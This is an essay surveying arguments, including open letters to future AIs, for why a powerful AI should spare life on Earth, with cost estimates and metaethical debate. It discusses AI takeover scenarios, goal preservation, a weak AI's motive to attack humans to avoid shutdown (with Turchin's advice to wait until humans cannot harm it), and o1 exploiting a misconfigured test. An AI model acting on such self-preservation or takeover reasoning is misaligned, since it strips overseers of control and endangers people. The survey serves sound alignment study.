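# Impartial arguments that an advanced AI should be nice to biological life

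## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A minority of arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) address the AI itself rather than people. They concern whether a very capable AI would have any reason to care about life on Earth if nobody had managed to build such care into it. In *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AI systems, Chakrabarti (2025) asks them to be "nice" to Earth-based life. Chakrabarti assumes a reader who neither loves nor hates humanity and who could use the atoms in human bodies for something else, an image that comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The question is what argument for Earth's life would count as a reason to a reader with no stake in being human.

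### The terms

An impartial reason does not depend on who the agent is or which group it belongs to. "This forest is ours" is a partial reason, while "creatures in this forest can suffer" is impartial, if it is a reason at all, because anybody could take it up. An argument is substrate-neutral if its conclusion is the same whether a mind or organism is made of cells, silicon or anything else. An argument can be substrate-neutral without being impartial. For example, robots could follow a rule that everyone should favour their own family, but the rule would have each agent favour different individuals. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. A dog is a moral patient on most views and a chair on almost none. Plants, species, ecosystems and AI systems are the hard cases. They matter here because "Earth's life" includes far more than humans, and an argument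 that establishes the moral standing of people may not apply to other organisms, such as beetles.

Niceness can be divided into three grades. The lowest is sparing, which means the AI leaves Earth's life alive and with the conditions it needs to continue. The definition includes those conditions because an AI that killed nothing directly but took the sunlight would still exterminate everything. The middle grade is leaving living things what they need to go on as they do now, with room to spread and, for humans, the freedom to run their own affairs. The highest is actively helping life to flourish.

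Writers vary considerably in how much they ask of an AI. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, describes a "minimal benevolence" under which the AI prevents human death and can cure ageing, which is already a great deal of help. Chakrabarti asks the AI not to "Replace" humans, defined as killing or enslaving them, making them suffer materially more than they do now, or altering the ecological conditions that let them survive. This definition expressly allows the AI to control the rest of the accessible universe.

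Reasons for an AI to be nice to biological life can be moral or prudential. A prudential reason depends on the AI's own goals, whatever they are, while a moral reason holds regardless of them. For example, an AI has a moral reason to be nice to whales because they can suffer, and it may also have a prudential reason because they might turn out to be useful. The prudential reason would no longer apply if the AI learned that whales were useless. The moral reason would still apply, but the AI might ignore it.

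An AI may ignore a moral argument because an agent can have a reason to act without being motivated by it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares in the ordinary way about his pains and pleasures, except those that will happen on a future Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, since the agony gives the man a reason to avoid it. Yet the man may plan brilliantly and know every relevant fact without being motivated by that reason. An AI could be just as indifferent to the suffering of every animal on Earth, so anyone who offers it a moral argument has to show both that the reason is sound and that it would change what the AI does.

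### Intelligence, goals and means

Bostrom's example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He describes AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or maximize the number of paperclips. He allows exceptions in extreme cases: a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely people are to build them. Philosophers dispute it, mainly over whether moral truths could motivate any mind that understood them. Researchers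 call an AI misaligned if its final goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what humans value.

The instrumental convergence thesis, from the same paper, is that some intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue them. One is staying in existence, since an AI that wants to count grains of sand can't do so once it stops running. Another is acquiring resources, which puts agents in conflict with Earth's life because it occupies a planet and consists of usable matter. Bostrom also lists keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

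This last tendency is a problem for anyone who writes to an AI. The AI has a standing reason to resist an argument meant to give it new final goals, but good reason to listen to one that shows a better way to achieve the goals it already has. That is probably why the people who have written such letters rely so heavily on appeals to prudence.

### The letters

Turchin considers Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal the most explicit of the attempts before his own. Nelson publicly promised that if humans ever had a friendly AI, it would recreate the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, place the copy in a simulated world, and switch it off if it destroyed the simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it was not the copy. The plan assumes that a text written today might change the behavior of an AI that its designers could no longer control. It only works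 if the AI reads the promise and worries about being the copy before it acts. The blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) lists six ways in which such a plan could fail, the first being that the AI destroys the world before it considers the idea.

In the same year J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, opened his book *Beyond AI* with a letter to future AIs that contained no threats. He urged them to keep the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that humans had given them and to study the problem that a conscience solves, which is how to cooperate. In a later chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he argues that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the short run, and that a smarter agent is more likely to see this. Hall added to the genre the claim that morality is itself good strategy, so that an AI with no moral feelings would have grounds to act as if it had them.

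Turchin's message is far longer, with around 40 reasons. He grants that any one of them may look weak and relies on their combined weight. One numbered section is a single sentence pleading with the AI not to kill us. He imagines the reader as a paperclip maximiser and tries to show that it would end up with more paperclips if it kept humans alive. A full superintelligence would presumably have worked out every argument a human could offer, so Turchin writes to "Young AI", a system that has begun to improve itself but has not yet reached superintelligence. He regards the message as the last line of defence, useful only after every other safeguard has failed, and guesses that publishing it raises humanity's chance of survival by on the order of one per cent.

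In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller turned much of this material into a letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. They wrote it so that people would want to read it too, hoping that some would improve the arguments and that copies would end up in the training data of later models. The letter gives a moral reason as well as strategic ones. There may be a universal morality that the AI has yet to discover, and an AI that had already killed everyone might then find that it had made a terrible mistake.

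Chakrabarti's letter reworks that one and keeps some passages word for word. It extends the plea to the planet's ecology and makes the search for impartial arguments an explicit aim. It also makes more of a positive case for what humans contribute, chiefly that they make meaning as well as process information. Chakrabarti admits that an AI that takes substrate-neutral arguments seriously might come back with a strong one for humans making way for it, and does not claim to rule this out. He closes by asking for a deferral, perhaps of some hundreds of years, and for the AI to consult a reasonably large number of reflective humans first.

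### Four tests

The letters list many reasons without much sorting, which makes sense if the aim is to persuade an unknown reader by any means available. To judge which reasons are good, we need to examine them one at a time, and four questions are worth asking about each.

An impartial argument's premises must not appeal to being human or biological. An argument fails this test if it works only on a reader who has already taken humanity's side. *An Open Letter to Future AI* (Byrne, 2025) offers a premise that passes easily, that "all forms of intelligence are worth preserving and propagating." This premise doesn't favour biological intelligence over artificial intelligence, but it also gives little reason to preserve life that isn't intelligent, such as plants.

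One test of an argument is whether it would persuade an AI with arbitrary goals. If the orthogonality thesis holds, an advanced AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. No argument will persuade every possible mind. *Adam Elga on deterrence* describes an AI with a final goal of never letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment, even when giving way would serve its other goals. The test is therefore how much of the range of possible goals an argument covers, and whether that range includes the goals of the AIs people are likely to build.

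Arguments differ in whether they protect the life that now exists or only something of equal value. Philosophers call beings replaceable under a theory if it permits destroying one provided another with at least as much welfare takes its place. An impartial argument from the value of happiness or complexity can still permit an AI to clear the planet of life and replace it with something that has more of that value. Milder versions appear in the letters. Turchin suggests that an AI in need of matter could upload human minds, use the atoms, and recreate Earth once resources are easier to obtain. Chakrabarti begs an AI set on destruction to at least make sure it can restore the planet afterwards. It is far from obvious that the people on a restored Earth would be the people who died, and adding up total value would not capture the difference.

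One test of an argument is whether it still holds when the gap in power is very large. Hall admits that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocity on which his case for conscience depends. Peter (2007), reviewing Hall's book *Beyond AI* under the same title, objects that Hall notices this danger and then dismisses it. Peter draws a comparison with the Neanderthals, who had little opportunity to adapt while humans accumulated knowledge, but cannot say whether they would have fared better by learning to trade with humans. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the arguments most vulnerable to this test are those that assume the weaker party has something to offer or some way to retaliate.

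### "We made you, so you owe us"

A weak argument shows how the tests work. Several of the letters remind the AI that humans created it, and Chakrabarti uses the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase for such machines, "mind children". Taken by itself, the argument is that a created being owes its creator something, and that an AI should at least let its creators live.

The principle is substrate-neutral, since it mentions neither humans nor cells, and an AI that had built another AI could invoke it just as well. It is less clearly impartial, because a debt binds only the debtor, and an AI that arrived from another star would owe Earth nothing. The support for the principle also seems specific to humans. In a note to the letter, Chakrabarti concedes that descent alone may imply no obligation, and that children's duties to their parents may be conventions that humans adopted in their own narrow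 biological and social setting. Humans also usually feel gratitude in response to a kindness. Hall observed that the military and corporations were paying for much of the most advanced AI research, and a machine that a company built to make money might reasonably doubt that its creation was a kindness.

Arbitrary goals are a bigger problem for the argument. Repaying a debt would not help the sand-counter count sand, so it could understand the principle, and even agree that it states a moral truth, and still go on counting. Turchin tries to turn the debt into a matter of decision theory with another of Parfit's examples. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert who can pay for a ride only after they reach town. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying, and a driver who foresees this will leave him in the desert, so the man is better off being the sort of person who pays. In Turchin's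 analogy, humans are the driver, the AI is the stranded man, its existence is the ride, and its benevolence is the payment.

But the example depends on a driver who can tell what the passenger will do and who would otherwise drive on. AI developers cannot tell what their AI will do, and they are building it anyway. Turchin notices part of this problem when he says that if he declined to build an AI, another group might build one half a year later. He answers that theirs would be a different AI with different goals. That is true, but it shows only that this particular AI was lucky to exist, not that anyone made its existence conditional on its treating humans well.

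The argument from gratitude does better at protecting life that already exists, though only some of it. A debt of gratitude is owed to particular beings, and the AI could not settle it by killing them and benefiting others. Gratitude therefore gives the AI a reason not to replace existing beings with new ones, which many grander arguments do not. It is harder to say whom the AI owes. Chakrabarti tells the AI that large teams of humans, as well as other AI systems, very likely made it. It would then owe gratitude to machines, to engineers, and perhaps to everyone whose writing was in its training data. It would owe none to whales or oak trees, so the argument would protect them only as far as the humans it owes needed them or asked for them.

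An obligation to the weak does not lapse because they are weak, so an AI's greater power would not cancel anything it owed its makers, though they would have no way to enforce it. How much it would owe them is also unsettled. Hall imagines offering a contract to an AI that does not yet exist: "If you'll work for me as a slave, I'll build you." The AI might well accept, as many people have chosen slavery over death, but Hall notes that nobody now thinks such a bargain between humans is moral. Making someone therefore does not entitle the maker to demand whatever they like in return. Sparing the makers is a far smaller demand than slavery and may well be fair, but the reason would have to be something other than the fact that they made the AI.

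## What it would cost a powerful AI to spare life on Earth

How large a sacrifice it would be for an AI to spare life on Earth depends on what it would give up and how much else it has. For a very powerful AI the sacrifice would be small, because the Solar System has so much energy and matter elsewhere. Some people expect a superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone for that reason alone. But it would still give up something, and for a weaker AI the sacrifice could be large.

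### Sunlight, matter and time

One thing an AI would give up by sparing life on Earth is sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, sunlight is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius, so it intercepts (R/2d)² of the Sun's output. Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, which makes this fraction about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, uses it to estimate how much of its energy an AI would lose by leaving a hole for Earth in a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its light.

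A hole in the shell would not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the shell would also give off heat. Nearly all the energy the AI captures eventually has to leave the shell as infrared radiation, whatever the AI uses it for. If the shell lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly, that infrared would bring Earth about as much power as sunlight does now, on top of the sunlight coming through the hole. A planet's absolute temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so doubling the power would warm Earth by around 50 °C and kill most of what lives on the surface. The AI would have to shade the planet or send its waste heat in other directions. Either would probably be easy for an AI that can enclose a star, but would take additional resources.

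Leaving Earth's matter alone would be a much bigger sacrifice, at least at first. Turchin puts the planet's mass at 6 × 10²¹ tonnes and estimates that this is about half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner Solar System. An AI building a Dyson shell quickly from nearby rock would lose about half its material by sparing Earth, a share about a billion times larger than the share of sunlight it would lose. Turchin thinks an AI in such a hurry would take the planet apart, although Earth's strong gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids. Earth's share of the available material would shrink as the AI spread to other stars. If they have similar amounts of rock around them, Earth would be about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the rock in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

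An AI could also burn living things for energy. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is very little compared with the Sun's energy, but Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI can take both. An indifferent AI would consider only whether the biosphere holds more energy than collecting it would use.

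Sparing Earth would also slow the AI down. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's essay that the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a likelier threat to the climate than a Dyson shell, so an AI that wanted to keep Earth livable would have to build more slowly. Any delay would lose the AI some resources, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a similar figure. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He does not derive that fraction, but it is about the right size, because if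 galaxies slip out of reach over billions of years, one year is roughly a billionth of the time available, and a month is a good deal less.

How much of its resources an AI would have to give up depends on what it wants to keep. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth without catastrophic damage would probably still take less than a billionth. Keeping humans alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would take even less, and keeping them only as uploads (computer emulations of their brains) might take around a trillionth. But these last two options save only humans, and whales and oak trees would survive only if the AI preserved something close to the whole planet.

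The last item is the danger humans pose to the AI. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. A later commenter on Soares's essay answers that even several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' food, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That seems a good answer for an AI that already dominates its surroundings. But it would be a grim way to spare people, because under that much surveillance they would not be free to run their own affairs.

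### The price of human atoms

Turchin estimates the share of available matter that an AI would need to house humanity. The International Space Station has a mass of about 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes each, and he assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tonnes per person. A habitat for all of humanity would then need about 100 billion tonnes. Earth has 60 billion times that mass, and the easily available solid matter comes to about twice Earth's mass, so the habitat would take roughly one part in 100 billion of that matter.

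Turchin's figure of 10⁻¹¹ is for housing humans in space after the AI has taken the planet, although he calls it the price of humans' atoms. He puts the total mass of human bodies at a billion tonnes, a hundredth of the habitat's, so the figure for the atoms alone would be about 10⁻¹³. Neither number covers the oceans, the soil or any other species. To spare Earth's life, an AI confined to the Solar System would have to leave all of Earth's matter where it is, so 10⁻¹¹ is much too low an estimate for that case.

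### Why a weak AI would pay more

All these shares assume an AI that controls at least one star. An AI confined to Earth could collect little sunlight beyond what falls on the planet, so Earth's share would be nearly all of its supply. People, farms and power stations would be among the nearest useful things. Turchin adds that human bodies contain carbon, which the AI could conveniently use as fuel or to build very small machines.

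Humans could also still switch such an AI off. Turchin guesses that this would be a billion times worse for the AI than going without human atoms, so fear of shutdown would give it a much stronger motive to attack than wanting the atoms would. He still advises it not to attack, because an attempt at mass killing would unite people against it and make a shutdown more likely. It could instead get much of what it wanted by selling people medicines that slow ageing, until no human weapon could harm it. This is sensible advice for an AI that can wait, but Christiano worries about AIs that can't. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or find that killing people is the only way to be sure they won't act against it. Two AIs at war with each other might both strip Earth for resources, because a lead of a few days could decide which one gets most of the universe, even if those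 few days matter very little to AIs as a whole.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, also doubts that people would die passively as industry expanded around them. He thinks they would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Greenblatt's guess is less extreme: if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then living would die, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He counted killing during the takeover separately from killing by industry, and he calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. They show that an AI may have to decide what to do about humans when sparing them is most burdensome, and that people could die in the takeover even if the burden would be trivial a thousand years later.

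### When a small chance of gain is enough

Any argument that appeals to the AI's own goals has to beat this price. Let C be the cost of sparing Earth, as a share of the AI's resources. Let G be something the AI might gain by sparing Earth, measured in the same way, and let p be the amount by which sparing Earth raises the probability of that gain. An AI that wants to maximise its expected resources should spare Earth if

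p × G > C.

Whether a remote chance of reward is a good reason to spare Earth depends on what the AI would give up or risk by doing so. Suppose sparing Earth brings a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a thousandth of the AI's resources, perhaps as a reward from someone running a simulation that the AI might be in. The expected gain is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ of its resources, about twice what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI that never expected to have more than one star, and counted Earth as half its supply of rock, would need an expected gain hundreds of millions of times larger. A weak AI that thought sparing humans added one percentage point to its risk of permanent shutdown would need an expected gain above 0.01.

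Turchin has a longer version of the rule. He adds up the possible benefits of humans to the AI, including rewards from simulators and the fulfilment of bargains, and subtracts the danger humans pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. He claims, without proof, that the total stays above zero for as long as the AI exists, because both sides shrink as the AI grows but the benefits always shrink less. He suggests it is safe to say that humans are worth one per cent of all the resources available to any future AI. His argument depends almost entirely on this figure, which is a guess. If it were true, humans would be worth sparing under almost any estimate of the resources a powerful AI would give up to do so.

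An argument can meet the threshold and still fail to protect existing life if the AI could get the same reward another way. For example, if storing scans of human brains would earn the same reward, the reward would be a reason to store scans. To justify keeping the living planet, the extra benefit of keeping it would have to outweigh the extra resources needed.

### Cheapness is not a motive

Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because it would give up very little by doing so. He compares the AI with Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. If he spent $77 on a cookie, the purchase would be explained mostly by his wanting the cookie and very little by his wealth. In the threshold,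 C is small, but p × G can still be zero. An AI that has nothing to gain from sparing Earth, and doesn't care about anything on it, should refuse whenever C is above zero.

People often object that rich people do give money away. Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't deny that Arnault has done some good. But even if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before paying for three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things to pay for. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that humans could trade their work for sunlight, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone's work is worth more than the land they live on.

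Yudkowsky's argument needs at least one AI that wants all the sunlight. If every AI were easygoing and stopped after taking a few gigawatts, there would be plenty left for Earth. Yudkowsky answers that companies have no use for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count the project as a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a hacking test in which the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer.

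The example shows only persistence at a task, which doesn't imply wanting all the energy available. Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to expect an AI to want that much. He expects training to produce a jumble of goals, and thinks at least one would probably have no upper limit, so a little more energy would always serve it a little better. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, if that took the least effort. Reasonable people doubt these predictions, but his argument works even if they are false for most AIs. Greenblatt likewise argues that if only some powerful AIs wanted to expand rapidly, the expansion would still happen unless the others made a deal with them or fought them.

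Yudkowsky disputes only the inference that Earth would be safe because the Solar System is large. He grants that an AI that cared about humans would keep them alive. Such an AI would not need a large Solar System to do this. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or about 800 gigawatts in total, which is a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

### Might AIs care slightly?

Christiano starts from the same low estimate but draws a different conclusion. If sparing humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, then even a very slight preference for or against humans will matter more than those resources. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident that an AI would have no such preference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would spend more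 than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Minds seem to form their preferences messily, and a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a little concern for others.

Christiano is talking about care for weak creatures that already exist, and for what they themselves want. People care a little about what existing cows want, even though they kill cows when it suits them. Humans are the only example of minds at this level, and they evolved without any deliberate effort to make them kind. He also sees little selection pressure against tiny amounts of kindness. He regards human kindness as weak evidence about AIs, but better than guesses about the space of all possible minds, especially since AIs learn from human writing and their makers reward them for appearing kind.

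Soares replies that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving alignment in full. He allows that an AI might well care about something roughly like humans. But people who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals, and an AI that set out to preserve humanity might end up with an optimised imitation of it, which he doesn't count as survival.

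Soares and Christiano then argued about what it would mean to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences. Soares imagined an AI that granted people's wishes in a way that left only the most careful wishers alive and well. He also suspected that humans who met a young alien species would rather teach it about friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano thought most people would ask the creatures what they wanted, notice that they objected to being killed, and try something else. People who were afraid of doing harm could leave the creatures alone. Soares partly conceded, and came to think it more plausible than before that a misaligned AI would keep the humans who already existed and warp them to its taste.

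Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here. An AI doesn't need a perfect theory of human interests to know that people don't want to die. But he has to assume that the AI cares about what creatures want, and Soares's examples show how easily an AI's concern for humans could be concern for something other than what they want. The kindness Christiano describes would also extend only to creatures that want things. It might cover cows and perhaps fish, but it would protect plants only for the sake of the animals that need them.

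### From slight care to a share of resources

Even an AI that cared slightly about life on Earth might not give up any resources to preserve it. One commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending one per cent of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer an extra galaxy to either, since a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars even if it is only a billionth of everything within reach.

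Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter was finally arranged would not keep humans. He predicts a different kind of care, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources however many it had. People sometimes care in this way, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thinks this is a sensible description of some human behaviour, and of minds modelled as a parliament of smaller agents that bargain with each other, but a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning. This is the most important disagreement in the debate, because the small share of resources needed to spare humans helps only if the AI budgets by shares. Greenblatt later estimated a probability of about 35 per cent that AIs would themselves care enough to spend over a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping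 humans alive. He put the probability that trade with other civilisations would give them a reason to do so at 75 per cent, provided that the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for something else.

Competition could also eliminate AIs that care slightly about humans. If many AIs build successors and compete for resources, those that devote nothing to humans will grow a little faster, and after enough generations their values may be the only ones left. This would happen slowly if sparing humans really took only a billionth of an AI's resources. Greenblatt worries about an industrial race in which any single AI would have to give up a substantial part of what it could win to protect humans. AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing to leave Earth alone, or one AI could get so far ahead that it had no competitors. A patient AI might instead put its values aside until it had won.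 That would work for a goal such as counting sand, but not for helping people who would die during the race without its help.

Christiano accepts that enough training in situations where kindness is a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it. So his case depends on how people train AIs and how AIs interact afterwards, as well as on what minds in general are like.

If he is right, that is good news, but it doesn't give anyone an argument to put to an AI. An AI that already cares enough about weaker creatures to devote a billionth of its resources to them needs no persuading. The sand-counter on Boracay would not gain a reason to become slightly kind by learning that many other minds are. An impartial argument would have to show that weak creatures deserve concern whether or not the AI feels any. If such an argument led a powerful AI to devote even a fixed billionth of its resources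 to acting on it, that could be enough to keep Earth alive.

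## Whether a moral truth would move an AI

A sound argument that weak creatures deserve concern, whether or not an AI feels any, would protect them only if four things were true. There would have to be moral truths that don't depend on what any agent wants, and a sufficiently intelligent AI would have to discover them. Discovering them would have to motivate the AI strongly enough to override its other goals. The truths would also have to favour protecting life on Earth.

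Each of these four claims could be false even if the others were true. If there are no moral truths, even the most conscientious AI will find none. If there are some, an AI could reason brilliantly about physics and still miss them. It could also find them and not care, or care a great deal and clear the planet of biological life because morality required it. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24 per cent.

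### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist would say that setting fire to a cat for fun would still be wrong if every human and every AI approved of it. Anti-realists deny that there are truths of this kind. Some think moral claims express the speaker's attitudes, some think they are true only relative to the speaker's values, and some think they are all false.

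The blog essay *Response to nostalgebraist* openly takes an anti-realist view of morality. Its author opposes pain and suffering but admits that a person born a sadistic sociopath would value them, and thinks no argument could show that person to be mistaken. This doesn't weaken the author's opposition to suffering. The author adds that if "good" meant whatever would motivate every intelligent being on reflection, nothing in the universe would be good.

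Realism is more popular than anti-realism among philosophers who work on the nature of morality. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. An argument that relies on moral truths therefore starts from a respectable but contested premise.

### Would an intelligent AI reflect on its goals?

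Some philosophers think people worried about AI have overlooked how much an intelligent machine would reflect. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. In the first, it means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, which is why the AI would escape control. In the second, it means only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that the agent takes as given.

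Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence can question its goals, because people do. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they seem to suppose that it could never work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary, because an AI that can think about its electricity supply should also be able to ask whether Go is worth playing.

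Olle Häggström, who co-wrote the 2023 appeal to superintelligence with three others, replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021). He agrees that the AI could consider any thought a human can, but argues that being intelligent also means rejecting false thoughts. A smarter agent is less likely, for example, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. To an AI whose only goal is to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, its utility is exactly zero, so an intelligent AI would reject the thought as false.

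This reply works well for the word "utility", a technical term for how well an outcome serves an agent's goals, but less well for the word "wrong". People who call murder wrong are not usually describing their own goals, and an AI that had read a lot of human writing would know that. Häggström sees the problem and suggests two meanings for "negative utility" that don't depend on what the AI wants. It could mean more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure minus suffering, added up over all sentient beings. The AI could then agree that killing everyone scores badly by a standard it doesn't share, but it would still care only about Go.

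Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on them. Müller and Cannon anticipated this answer and replied that anyone who gives it must show that moral insight without moral motivation is possible. That is a fair demand, but it makes the dispute about whether such an agent is possible. If an agent can reflect on its goals and keep them anyway, "intelligence" can mean general intelligence in both premises of the argument about risk, and the argument is valid after all.

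### Would it find the truths?

In the pseudonymous blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues that an AI that reflected on morality would be unlikely to get it wrong. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would surely know that bachelors can't be married. If it can discover abstract truths like these, it should be able to discover moral truths too.

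The comparison with mathematics leaves out how an AI would learn that it had made a mistake. An AI that gets its calculus wrong will build rockets that miss, so its training and its own experiments will push it towards the right answers. It isn't clear what would go wrong for an AI with false moral beliefs. It could look for contradictions among them, but several sets of moral beliefs might be consistent, and the set it ended up with could depend on the beliefs it started with.

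Bostrom also allows that an agent might be superb at planning yet lack a faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) argues that even if rational agents do converge on the same values, this applies only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and that a machine could be extremely efficient at manipulating its surroundings without any.

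### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief can motivate by itself. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Suppose Ana says she ought to give blood. She has a free afternoon and no fear of needles, but feels no inclination to go. An internalist would say that she doesn't really believe she ought to. An externalist thinks she could believe it and still have no motivation to go. On this view, a professor of ethics could know what morality requires and give excellent advice about it without caring about any of it.

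According to Müller and Cannon, Immanuel Kant held that a more rational being both understands morality better and is more motivated to act on it, and David Hume denied this. Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Kant was right, and if the intelligence developers build into AI comes with his kind of rationality, AIs would become more moral as they became more capable. More ambitiously, some of Kant's successors try to derive moral duties from agency itself.

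Internalism seems to supply the missing step between knowing a moral truth and acting on it. According to Dung, Häggström pointed out in 2018 that if moral truths exist and are knowable, and internalism is true, then a superintelligence would have to be moral. Few philosophers accept all three premises. In the same 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of the specialists favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If their views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

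Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. They think moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh this motivation. An AI might not be psychologically normal. Even if it were somewhat motivated to do right, a stronger desire, such as a desire to count grains of sand, might outweigh that motivation.

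Dung grants the strong version of internalism and argues that it still doesn't help. Internalists accept that people like the amoral professor exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use the word "ought" without fully meaning it. Internalists would have to say the same about an AI that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. They would have shown only that the AI hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, not that such an AI was impossible.

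This is a strong objection. If genuine moral judgement includes motivation by definition, an AI needs more than intelligence to make such a judgement. Internalism therefore makes it easier to get from moral belief to action only by making the belief harder to form.

The evidence from people is mixed. *Response to nostalgebraist* offers high-functioning sociopaths as something close to proof that high intelligence can exist without compassion. Its author has known two sociopaths well, one of whom became head of research at a major university, and recalls, without being certain of the source, that telling sociopaths to be kind because it is right only makes them better at manipulating people. But Dung describes an opposing argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond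 to evidence may depend on each other. If so, most very intelligent AIs might have some moral sensitivity, even though an intelligent AI without any is possible.

### Why an AI might keep its goals

An AI's reason to keep its final goals still applies while it is questioning them. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its present goal would nearly always lead to more.

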